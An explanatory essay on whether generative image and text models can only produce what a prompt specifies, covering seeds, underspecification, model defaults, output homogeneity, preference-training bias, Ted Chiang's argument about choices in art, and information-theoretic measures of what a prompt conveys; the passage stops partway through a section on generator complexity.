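# Whether generative models can only produce what a prompt specifies, and how far creative intent can be put into words

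## What a prompt does and what is in dispute

A generative model is trained to produce text, images or sound by sampling from a probability distribution. A prompt is the words a person gives the model to steer what it produces. According to a common claim, such a model can only give people what they ask for, so its output is limited by how well they can describe what they want. One argument for the claim is that words lose much of what a person has in mind. A complication is that people often do not know what they want until they see it, so they have nothing to describe beforehand. An argument against the claim is that a person can make up for what the words left out by repeatedly choosing among finished variations.

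Suppose someone types "cat pirate" into an image generator. The prompt specifies a cat who is a pirate, but it leaves open the breed, the setting, the weather, whether the image looks like a photograph or a woodcut, and whether the cat is funny or frightening. The generated image fills in all of these details. The example comes from Max Kreminski, a researcher at Santa Clara University and the image-generation company Midjourney. Kreminski's paper *Endless Forms Most Similar* compares four images made from "cat pirate" with three made from more detailed prompts. Kreminski judges that the first four show little beyond the model's stereotypes of a cat and a pirate, while the other three suggest particular settings and stories.

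### How a prompt and a seed give one output

A trained model assigns probabilities, p(*x* | *c*), to possible outputs *x* given a prompt *c*. If the prompt is "cat pirate", cats in eyepatches are likely and teapots are very unlikely. Each time the model generates an output, it draws once from this distribution.

A computer makes the draw with a pseudorandom number generator, and the seed is the number that fixes where the generator starts. With the model and its settings held constant, the output is a function of the prompt *c* and the seed *s*, written *x* = g(*c*, *s*). Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with a field of random noise determined by the seed and remove the noise in steps, with the prompt guiding each step. Midjourney's *Seeds*, a help page for users, compares this noise to the static on a television screen. Midjourney accepts any whole number from 0 to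 4,294,967,295 as a seed and picks a new one at random each time unless the user locks it, which is why the same two words typed twice give two different cats.

Reusing the seed should reproduce the first cat. Adobe's *Understanding Firefly API Seeds* says the same seed, prompt and presets will produce the same image every time, but Midjourney describes results from a repeated seed in its version 8.1 as 99% identical and warns that a seed may stop working as expected after a break.

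Language models work on the same principle, except that the draws come one after another. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and everything before it:

p(*x* | *c*) = p(*x*₁ | *c*) · p(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) · p(*x*₃ | *c*, *x*₁, *x*₂) · …

Two stories from one prompt can share an opening and then part for good at the first token where the draws differ.

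A detail in an output can come from the prompt, the seed, or the patterns the model learned in training. Kreminski points out that only the prompt and the seed change from one run to the next. Everything else has to come from the model, which stays fixed. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) likewise names the prompt and the seed as the main sources of variation in a trained diffusion model's images. The seed is unrelated to what the person wants.

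Some systems use a language model to rewrite the user's text before the image model receives it. *Lens* (2026), which presents an image generator, includes the instructions for such a rewriter. The rewriter must not change the objects, attributes or setting that the user described, but it may add "reasonable visual details" to make the picture concrete. The image model then samples from p(*x* | *c*′), where *c*′ is the rewritten text, which the user may never have read. In the dispute over what people ask for, the prompt is still what the person typed, and the rewriter counts as part of the system.

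### Specifying, and what stays open

To specify is to narrow the set of outputs that would count as doing what the person asked. "A table for four at eight, by the window" specifies more than "a table". In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) take the underlying idea from the philosophy of mind, where a desire's conditions of satisfaction are what would have to be true for it to be fulfilled.

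Let S(*c*) be the set of outputs that satisfy a prompt *c*. Adding a condition to the prompt usually makes the set smaller, so S("cat pirate in a storm") lies inside S("cat pirate"). The model's distribution differs from this set because it gives every output a weight instead of only counting it in or out. The model may give some weight to outputs outside the set, so that it sometimes returns a dog when the prompt asks for a cat. Within the set, it may weight some outputs far more heavily than others, even though they all satisfy the prompt equally well.

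A prompt is underspecified when many noticeably different outputs would satisfy it. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, give the example "a robot and its pet in a tree", which doesn't specify the kind of pet, the viewpoint or the visual style. They distinguish underspecification from ambiguity. "The man picked up the bat" is ambiguous because it has two meanings, and learning that the bat is for baseball resolves the ambiguity but leaves the bat's colour unspecified. They argue that any description of reasonable length omits much of what a realistic scene would show. A picture of a pet has to show a particular kind of animal, unless the artist hides it, even if the description says only "pet".

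Models therefore have defaults, which are details they tend to supply when a prompt doesn't specify them. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of "a wedding cake", which may always come out tall, tiered and white. A default is a pattern in the distribution of a model's outputs, so one white cake could be an accident of the random seed, but thirty out of thirty could hardly be. Defaults are still common in recent image models, and *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured stereotyped ones in four of them.

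People can leave details out of a prompt for quite different reasons. The simplest is that they do not mind how the detail turns out. Someone who wants a cat pirate for a child's party invitation may be happy with any colour of fur. Ram and colleagues call such a gap "underconstrained", meaning that any reasonable choice will do.

Latent intent is a preference the person already has but has not put into words. The same parent may be picturing the family's grey, one-eyed cat and not think to mention it. Sometimes the preference is also hard to state. Ram and colleagues describe a user who knows exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but cannot state the criteria to a system meant to watch for it.

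Unformed intent is a preference that does not exist until the person meets something to react to. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imagined user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is neutral and formal, which feels wrong to the user. The user suggests "maybe a unique tone?" but has no answer when the assistant asks which tone. The user then finds a very emotional draft too much and a toned-down one too distant. It takes several more turns before the user comes to want an essay that is emotionally restrained but still personally revealing.

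Kim and colleagues also formalise this. Let I*ₜ* be the set of requirements the user has formed by turn *t*, and R(I*ₜ*) the refinements the user has not formed but would adopt if something brought them up. The user can ask only for what is in I*ₜ*. When a response shows or mentions a refinement in R(I*ₜ*), that refinement moves into I*ₜ*₊₁. For example, someone who wants a poem with "an animal" sees a draft about a dog, realises that the animal should be a pet, and may later decide on a cat. In their simulation, though, the whole tree of refinements exists from the start, and the user only uncovers it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and say that real users may instead construct their intents during the exchange. The intent of their simulated users therefore falls somewhere between latent and unformed as defined here, because these users are disposed to want the cat but do not yet want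 it.

An observer usually can't tell these cases apart. The indifferent parent, the one picturing the family cat and the one with no picture in mind may all type the same two words, and may even click on the same image out of four.

### Three readings of the claim

"A model can only produce what the prompt specifies" can mean several things, so two people arguing about it may each be defending a different one.

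On what might be called the content reading, the person asked for everything in the output. One could test this by checking whether each feature of the picture is in the prompt. The most direct evidence is about what models add when a prompt leaves details out. A defender can reply that anyone who asks for a cat also asks for fur of some colour, so an orange cat is no addition, although asking for some colour is not the same as asking for orange. How far this reply helps depends on how much models add and how regularly they add the same things.

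The quality reading is that nothing good appears unless the person asked for it. On this reading, a model can add things the prompt didn't specify, but they will be filler. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) provides a fitting example. The prompt "Write a toast for Taylor" is likely to get something generic, and the person does better by mentioning that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring, that the toast should last about five minutes, and that it should have a joke and a word about golf. Defaults matter to this reading too, since a default can be dull or just right. The argument about unformed intent also matters, because if some preferences form only on sight, a person may be delighted by a lantern on the ship's rail that they could not have requested. Whether a result counts as good also depends on who is judging, since the person who typed the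 prompt may judge differently from a stranger who sees only the picture.

The intention reading is that the output carries no more of the person's intention than the prompt did. This could be true even of a beautiful picture full of detail that nobody requested. It is close to what Kreminski calls the "dearth of the author". A writer who produces fifteen hundred words by hand makes about fifteen hundred decisions, and usually more. Someone who gets the same length from a one-sentence prompt makes far fewer, so their intention is spread thinly over the text. Two arguments about prompts bear on this reading, one about how much information a prompt carries and one about what is hard to put into words. The argument from selection is that a person can also contribute after the prompt is finished, for example by rejecting forty pictures of cats and keeping the forty-first. Experiments on repeated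 attempts can show how close such contributions bring people to the result they intended.

Much of this dispute depends on how "intention" is defined. Kreminski uses the word broadly, for the shifting mix of thoughts and feelings that leads an artist to make a piece and to accept it as worth showing. By that definition, keeping the forty-first cat already expresses intention. Kreminski mentions but sets aside a narrower definition, in which an intention is something the artist can articulate and has in full before the work begins. Keeping the cat would then express intention only if it served a wish the artist already had.

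"Carries" is ambiguous too. Suppose the parent who pictured the grey, one-eyed cat types the two words, and the seed happens to yield a grey, one-eyed cat. The output matches the latent intent, but none of that intent reached the model. The output carried more of the intention than the prompt did if "carrying" means matching, but not if it means conveying. A default that suits most people is hard to classify, because it matches their wishes regularly rather than by luck, even though they never expressed them.

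American copyright law addresses a related question. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Inside the Copyright Office's Report, Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) reports the Office's conclusion that copyright can protect AI outputs only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements, and that merely providing prompts does not meet that standard. This is a test of authorship under one country's statute. It is closer to the intention reading than to the others, but someone could accept the legal rule and still think that much of a prompter's intention reaches the output.

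### The gulf of envisioning

Researchers who study how people use computers have identified points at which a person's intention can be lost. The older part of this work is Donald Norman's 1988 framework, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises. Norman describes two problems, both of which can arise with a door handle. The gulf of execution is the trouble people have in working out how to get a device to do what they want, and the gulf of evaluation is their trouble in interpreting what the device has done.

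Norman divided an interaction into seven stages: setting a goal, forming an intention, specifying the actions, carrying them out, perceiving the result, interpreting it, and comparing it with the goal. According to Subramonyam and colleagues, most research on interfaces took the second stage for granted, since the intention behind an action such as pressing the "Bold" button is obvious. A prompt removes the need for the button, which narrows the gulf of execution, but the user must still form an intention precise enough to act on. They define the gulf of envisioning as the distance between a person's initial intentions and a prompt written with foresight of how the model can turn those intentions into a good output. They divide it into three gaps.

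The capability gap concerns what the model can do and how to set it a task it can accomplish. A human writer cutting a two-page text to one page would have to choose what to put first, which nuances to keep and what to drop, and a user who asks a model to do it may not know which of these choices to spell out. The instruction gap concerns how to word the request. Small changes of wording can alter a model's output considerably, and users have to learn by experience what a word like "punchy" will do. The intentionality gap concerns what to expect from the output. People who state only a goal skip the planning they would have done if they had written the toast themselves, so they have no standard to judge the finished text by and find it hard to say whether the model could do better. Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish this from Norman's gulf of evaluation. Clearer feedback from the interface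 can help people who can't make out what a system did, but it won't by itself give them an idea of what the toast should be like.

Latent intent is most likely to be lost at the instruction gap, where a person knows what they want but lacks the words for it. Unformed intent falls mainly under the intentionality gap. The capability gap can affect either kind, since people who assume the model can't produce something may leave it out of the prompt or never develop the idea.

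The account is theoretical. Subramonyam and colleagues built it from cognitive psychology and an analysis of existing interfaces, and it does not measure how much intention is lost at each gap. Later researchers have applied it beyond chatbots. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) applies it to image tools and notes that people who get few clues about how a system works make up folk theories, which are good enough for basic use but then fail. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a tool for designers of model-generated interfaces. The tool tries to narrow the gulf of evaluation by generating repeatedly, so that the designer sees some of the range of possible outputs instead of just one. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), the gulf of envisioning returned after the opening prompt at every step where the user had to intervene, because users who saw what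 needed to change still had to work out how to say it.

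## What a model adds that the prompt did not specify

The dispute over what a machine can add to its instructions is older than generative models. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything, and that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". By an order she meant a series of operations, fed to the engine on punched cards, and the person giving it did not have to know the result. Her notes explain how twenty-five such cards could compute as many terms as anyone wanted of the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in mathematical analysis.

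In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered Lovelace along with other objections to the idea that machines can think. He noted that a blunter version of her remark, that a machine can *only* do what we know how to order it to do, adds the word "only". To the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, he replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought that people who deny machines can surprise us assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once, and so they undervalue the work of deriving them.

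But surprise is easy to produce. Turing had written a small program that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies. An image generator's random seed can also surprise people, and nobody would credit the seed with originality. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* calls it peculiar that he turned Lovelace's remark about originating into one about surprise. His reply establishes that people don't foresee everything that follows from their instructions, but it doesn't refute the content reading, on which the person asked for everything in the output. For example, someone who asks for the fiftieth Bernoulli number has asked for exactly one thing and may still be surprised by it.

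Turing's discussion of learning machines applies more closely to generative models. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often know very little about what goes on inside it, which makes it strange to hold that the machine does only what we know how to order. Training produced the steps for drawing a cat in an eyepatch, and nobody wrote them out, so a person who types "cat pirate" isn't giving an order in Lovelace's sense.

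### Stating a test without describing the answer

People can ask for something they could not describe if they can say how to recognise it. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than that, meaning that the largest possible number of pairs grows no faster than *n*¹⁺ᵒ⁽¹⁾, where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Disproving this requires a fixed δ above zero and arrangements with at least *n*¹⁺ᵟ pairs for infinitely many *n*.

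In May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had found such arrangements, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid is based on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* with *a* and *b* whole. The new construction replaces them with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries create more unit distances. Number theorists already knew these systems well, but their relevance to the problem came as a great surprise.

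Here the set S(*c*) of outputs that satisfy the request contains every sound proof or disproof of the conjecture. The request defines that set precisely, since mathematicians can check whether a candidate belongs to it, yet for almost eighty years nobody could produce one. The question is stated in terms of points and distances, with no reference to number systems. The model did give people what they asked for, as a defender of the common claim can point out. But people could ask for far more than they could describe, so the limits of their description did not limit the output.

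Creative requests seldom come with a test this good. Some of their conditions are easy to check, such as whether a sonnet has fourteen lines or a kitchen has four chairs. But a good sonnet differs from a lifeless one in how readers respond, which varies from reader to reader. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 people judge which of two answers to an open-ended request was better, and across many such pairs the judges often split. The person making the request may also not know what they prefer until they see it, in which case they can't write a test for it beforehand.

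*ACVA-Bench* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to test looser requests. It gives image models single abstract words and scores the pictures against questions drawn from dictionary definitions. For "loyalty", the questions cover an ongoing relationship and sustained support, because two people standing side by side need not be loyal. Three human judges who applied the scoring agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.62, and the automatic scorer's correlation with them was 0.36. Such a test can roughly measure whether a picture conveys loyalty, but not whether it is the picture someone wanted.

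Even in mathematics, the test covers only part of what people care about. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician whom OpenAI quotes on the disproof, asks whether any given AI proof has taught us something new about the problem. His answer in this case was "a moderated yes", a judgement that no proof checker could have made.

### What fills the gaps

Abstract words also make a good test of the content reading, because the prompt specifies so little. Wang and colleagues gave six models only a word and asked for an image that expressed it without containing text. They used 150 Chinese words and collected three images per word from each model, for a total of 2,700. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 conveyed the meanings best, and 90.4% of its images passed. The content reading fails here because those images conveyed the meanings through objects that the prompt did not specify, such as wedding rings for "marriage"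 and a bird in flight for "freedom".

The same objects also recurred. Wang and colleagues separately measured how much a model's three images for each word differed in appearance and in central metaphor. For 112 of the 150 words, GPT-Image-2's images varied less than the midpoint for all the models on both measures. NextStep-1.1, whose images rarely passed, varied more in appearance, but for 31.3% of the words the style and composition changed while the metaphor stayed the same. These comparisons include only models and use three images per word, so they don't show how much human illustrators' images would vary.

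Some defaults appear when the words in a prompt mean little to the model. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), a study of Midjourney, reports that quite dissimilar prompts produced nearly the same picture. One such picture, which the researchers nicknamed "Lady-Birdhead", shows a woman with a bird where a hat would be. Adding a style to the prompt changed the look of a default image but not its motif.

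Arend Hintze of Dalarna University and colleagues ran an experiment, published in the journal *Patterns* in December 2025, that let models' defaults accumulate. Milton's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* presents the publisher's account of it. The researchers prepared 100 varied prompts of at most thirty words. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, made a picture from a prompt, and a second model, LLaVA, described the picture. The generator then made a new picture from the description, and the cycle continued for 100 rounds. One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents and trying to persuade the public to accept a fragile peace deal. The first image showed a man in a suit against newsprint, the 34th a classical library, and the last a luxurious sitting room with red sofas.

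Whatever the starting prompt, each run settled on one of twelve themes, among them gothic cathedrals, stormy lighthouses and sports. The researchers saw the same convergence with four image generators and four describers, with longer prompts, and with more randomness in the settings. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures held steady for hundreds of rounds and then sometimes jumped to a different stock theme.

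Each round can lose details from the original prompt, because neither model is given that prompt again. If the description leaves out the peace deal, the next picture is unlikely to show it, and whatever the generator adds instead enters the next description as though someone had specified it. The loops therefore show where the models' defaults lead when no person corrects them, which is a harsher test than ordinary use. Hintze attributes the final images largely to the training images, which have in common the subjects people like to photograph.

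Models also have defaults when they write prose, and models from different companies share them. In their main analysis, Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely pairs of embeddings matched, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

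Any two answers to the same question will be somewhat similar, so these figures need a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Same-request pairs in general exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Some sameness therefore remains beyond this baseline, but less than the original comparison suggested.

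Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, the best-known example from the earlier study by Jiang and colleagues. That study had described two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In the 750 new answers, a river appeared in 80.5% but a weaver in only 13.6%, and about thirty-five other comparisons also appeared. This spread can be summarised by the effective number of metaphors, exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the share of metaphor *i*. Two equally common metaphors give exactly 2. The figure for all the answers was 6.23, largely because some models replied with several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, it was 1.86.

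Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics in the test, and people may use the river metaphor as often as models do, since it is among the oldest metaphors for time. Nobody has yet properly compared the two. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdsourced writers but set it aside because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Why preference training narrows the range

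A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict text. Developers usually turn it into an assistant by training it further on people's preferences between answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace much of the sameness in assistants' answers to these people's tendency to favour familiar text, which the paper calls typicality bias. They tested for this bias on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters still tended to give a higher score for overall helpfulness to whichever answer a base model made more probable.

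The effect on training follows from a short derivation. Let p₀(*x* | *c*) be the base model's distribution and r(*x*, *c*) the true merit of output *x*. Raters who like the familiar reward r(*x*, *c*) + α log p₀(*x* | *c*), where α measures the strength of the bias. Training maximises this reward, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to where it started. The best solution is

p*(*x* | *c*) ∝ p₀(*x* | *c*)ᵞ · exp(r(*x*, *c*)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

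If α is positive, γ is greater than 1. Suppose two jokes are equally funny, but the base model is three times as likely to produce one as the other. The exponential term is the same for both, so training changes the odds from 3:1 to 3ᵞ:1, which is 9:1 if γ is 2 and 27:1 if γ is 3. A mild preference for the familiar can therefore decide which of several equally good answers the model gives. Creative requests have many such answers, unlike a sum, which has only one correct answer. In the helpfulness ratings, α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

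The derivation assumes that training reaches its optimum, and the bias is probably one cause among several. *Verbalized Sampling* cites earlier findings that the penalty term tends to amplify majority answers, and that fine-tuning on example answers can reduce variety before any training on preferences. The evidence also concerns text rather than images. In Wang and colleagues' results, the image model that conveyed meanings best was the least varied. This fits the same pattern but could have other causes, including the habits of photographers that Hintze mentions.

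### Getting variety back

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose rewording the prompt, a method they call verbalized sampling. Five separate requests for a joke about coffee may return the same pun five times. If a single prompt asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the most likely response is a set of different jokes. In creative writing, the method raised measured diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a direct request. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates that it recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

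Much of the gain comes from asking for several answers at once. The table gives average diversity scores out of 100.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Several answers in a list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Several answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Human raters also found the jokes more varied when they came from lists. On a four-point scale of dissimilarity, pairs of jokes scored 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), however, found no reliable advantage from adding probabilities. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with a plain request and 87.2% with probabilities, while adding them raised a small Llama model's coverage by about one point.

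Other rewordings also help somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings on twelve topics. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something different. With the poet wording, a measure of how many independent directions the embeddings spread over rose from 43.7 to 120.2. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance, and the experiment did not establish whether the answers were good.

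None of these prompts describes a metaphor. An instruction to avoid clichés rules out some answers but does not specify what should replace them. People can use it to get unusual results that they could not have described, although even a hundred different metaphors may include none that they like.

### What models leave out or get wrong

The common claim assumes that models at least produce what a prompt asks for, and the image models of 2026 often come close. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) compares four of them on 48 detailed prompts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) scored 84.8 out of 100, FLUX.2 82.3, Ideogram 3.0 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 63.3. Gemini still missed an average of one requirement in every two prompts. Scores differed most on a prompt for a modern kitchen with exactly four chairs, two stools and a particular countertop.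 FLUX.2 scored 93.2 on it, while Hunyuan 3.0 miscounted most of the objects and scored 3.6.

Scores fall sharply on harder prompts. On *GenOlympiad* (2026), an October benchmark designed to test the limits of current image models, Nano Banana Pro scored 23.9 under strict scoring and 40.0 under relaxed scoring. The original Nano Banana scored 5.5 and 15.3, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9 and 29.6. OpenAI announced a successor to GPT-Image-2.5 in November in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

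A model may produce the wrong count because a default overrode the prompt, but these scores don't separate such cases from other mistakes. A model can fail to produce what a prompt describes even when the description is perfectly clear.

One result from *GenOlympiad* partly supports the claim that generative models can only produce what a prompt specifies. When a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score more than doubled, to 33.0, although spatial and 3D reasoning hardly improved. The image model had not changed, so the original wording had limited its score. But the better wording came from the language model, so the person did not have to supply it.

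### How good the unrequested details are

The unit distance disproof is a counterexample to the quality reading, which holds that models add nothing good beyond what was requested, because it meets the strictest standards using ideas that the question did not contain. In creative work, GPT-Image-2's high pass rate on single words suggests that unrequested details are often apt. Typicality bias is also a reason to expect many people to like these details, since raters tend to reward familiar ones. But the same detail, such as a bird in flight, may suit a charity's leaflet about freedom and be useless to an illustrator who has already drawn a dozen.

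A weaker version of the quality reading holds up. Models tend to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out with what is typical, so people who want something unusual usually have to ask for it. The rewording experiments suggest that a general request for something unusual changes the expression more than the ideas. A short prompt also contains little information that could distinguish one person's result from another's. The parent picturing a grey, one-eyed cat will probably have to specify that it has one eye.

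## How much information a prompt carries

Ted Chiang, a science fiction writer, argues in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (*The New Yorker*, August 2024) that a short prompt contains too few of a person's choices for the result to be art. He starts from the generalisation that art results from making a lot of choices. A fiction writer chooses almost every word, consciously or not, so a ten-thousand-word story takes something like ten thousand choices. Chiang admits that this oversimplifies. *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture* summarises him as saying that a painting probably takes about as many choices, and that photography also involves many, although it seems mechanical at first. A hundred-word prompt contains about a hundred choices, so a model that turns it into a ten-thousand-word story has to fill in for the other 9,900. Chiang concludes that these programs can't be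 effective tools for artists, because their selling point is that they generate vastly more than people put into them.

The argument depends on how many of the choices an artist has to make, and Chiang sets the number high. In Michigan Public's *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas* (2024), he says an artist needs control over every aspect of a painting and a writer over every sentence of a novel. He told Erickson (2025), in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, that he thinks of art as concentrated intention, which generative AI dilutes. This is the intention reading of the common claim, and Chiang could hold it even if the other 9,900 words were good.

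In the essay, Chiang makes an exception for a hypothetical image generator that lets a person enter tens of thousands of words over many sessions and gives very fine control over the picture. He accepts that someone who used it could deserve to be called an artist. With Erickson he put the same point in terms of degrees of freedom, meaning the number of independent ways in which a user can adjust something. An aeroplane has more of them than a car, so a pilot's yoke has to offer more than a steering wheel. Image-making requires a great many, which Photoshop offers, while a short text prompt offers few. Chiang adds that a good interface is predictable, so practised users know what each operation will do to the result. A longer prompt doesn't guarantee that, because models are so sensitive to wording. He is more doubtful about prose, saying in the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities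 Between Generative AI and Art* (2025) that a writer's medium is sentences and that he doesn't know what a technology for controlling them better would look like.

Literary critic Henry Oliver replied within days in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong* (Oliver, 2024), objecting that people can prompt a model repeatedly and that its choices change with the prompts. He also thinks AI may turn out to be a new medium, as film was, even if it never produces a traditional novelist. Chiang's exception already covers much of the first objection, because writing tens of thousands of words of prompts over many sessions is repeated prompting. Oliver and Chiang still disagree about whether existing tools give that kind of control.

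Another reply, *Sorry Ted Chiang, humans aren't very original either*, questions the count by pointing out that some choices are obvious extrapolations, almost like autocomplete. Its example is Chiang's own opening, which describes Roald Dahl's story about a machine that writes fiction. Journalists and bloggers had already used the story to introduce articles on generative AI. If many of a writer's ten thousand choices are this obvious, a model could make them without replacing much of what the writer contributes, though some of the hundred words in the prompt will be just as obvious.

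Chiang's premise about art is also open to dispute. Vlaad (2026), in *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some AI-generated images count as artworks on contemporary philosophical accounts. The question of how much a prompt conveys doesn't depend on a theory of art. Poole (2025), in *Why AI can't take over creative writing*, observes that the details a language model makes up may or may not be what the writer intended. Chiang's count includes every detail the model made up, whether or not it suits the writer.

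### A prompt in bits

Information theory measures choices in bits and gives obvious ones less weight. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, and an event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. A word that a reader could predict with 90% confidence carries about 0.15 bits, while a word with a one-in-a-thousand chance carries about 10 bits.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated how much information English carries. He had people guess a text one letter at a time, and from the number of guesses they needed he estimated 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character for readers who know the preceding hundred or so characters. Fifty English words take up about 275 characters, including spaces, so a fifty-word prompt carries roughly 165 to 358 bits. Prompts that string together unusual style terms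 are harder to predict than ordinary prose and would carry more.

At the usual 24 bits of colour per pixel, an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels comes to 25,165,824 bits. That is between 70,000 and 150,000 times the information in the prompt, so by this measure the person supplied almost none of the image's information.

The comparison is misleading, partly because 24 bits per pixel measures storage. It would measure information only if every colour were equally likely at every pixel, regardless of the neighbouring colours, and an image like that would look like static. Viewers also don't notice most differences between pixels. This is why compressed photographs look fine, and a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2025) extends the principle to MP3 files, which leave out sounds that listeners would hardly miss. The program *pixel counter*, by non4to, illustrates the point for images with grids of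 44 by 44 pixels filled with random colours. It counts the positions at which the grids differ and raises the question of whether they look different. With sixteen colours, two grids differ on average at 1,815 of their 1,936 positions, and both look like coloured noise.

The comparison also leaves out what the person and the model have in common. *How to Prompt?* (2022) notes that a text style is very hard to describe exactly but easy to request, for example with "in the prose of Shakespeare". Those 27 characters carry about 16 to 35 bits. The model learned from Shakespeare's writing in training, so the phrase only has to identify a pattern the model already contains.

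Engineers have used this to compress images. *Text + Sketch* (2023), by Lei, Uslu and colleagues, uses an algorithm to search for a short string of words that captures a picture. A receiver with the same image generator makes a new picture from those words. At very small file sizes, the method preserved the look and meaning of the originals better than compressors trained for the purpose, but preserving the layout also required sending a heavily compressed sketch of the outlines. The experiment shows that a few words can convey much of a picture when sender and receiver share a model, but that some of what matters is better sent in another form. It doesn't show that people could find the right words themselves, since the algorithm worked from the finished picture.

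A fairer calculation starts from the outputs the person would accept. Let *A* be the set of those outputs, and p(*A* | *c*) the model's chance of producing one of them from the prompt *c*. The prompt falls short by −log₂ p(*A* | *c*) bits. If half the images from "cat pirate" would do for a party invitation, the prompt is one bit short. If only one in a million would satisfy a parent picturing the family's grey, one-eyed cat, it is about 20 bits short, which is roughly the information that "grey, with one eye" carries at Shannon's rate.

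So a prompt can be tiny compared with the image and still be nearly long enough. Fifty words can carry plenty of information, since even 165 bits can distinguish about 5 × 10⁴⁹ alternatives. The parent's prompt falls short because it leaves out the grey fur and the missing eye. An illustrator who cares about the exact curve of the tail may fall short by many more bits and have no words to supply them. For someone with no preference yet, the set *A* doesn't exist, so the calculation can't be done.

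### Bowls of oatmeal

Game designers were dealing with sameness in generated work before image generators existed. Their programs use rules to assemble planets, weapons or landscapes, and Kate Compton, a researcher who worked on the game *Spore*, compared the results to ten thousand bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is unique because its oats lie differently, but people neither notice nor care about the differences.

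Rabii and Cook (2023), in *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, explain the problem with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A thousand zeros have low complexity because a two-line loop prints them. The first thousand prime numbers need a longer program. For a generator whose code is |*G*| bits long and which can produce *N* different outputs, they prove that the complexity *K\** of its most complex output lies between two limits:

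log₂ *N* ≤ *K\** ≤ |*G*| + log₂ *N*

The upper limit holds because the generator's code, plus log₂ *N* bits to identify the right input, is enough to reproduce any output. The lower limit holds because there are too few short programs for each of the *N* outputs to have its own.

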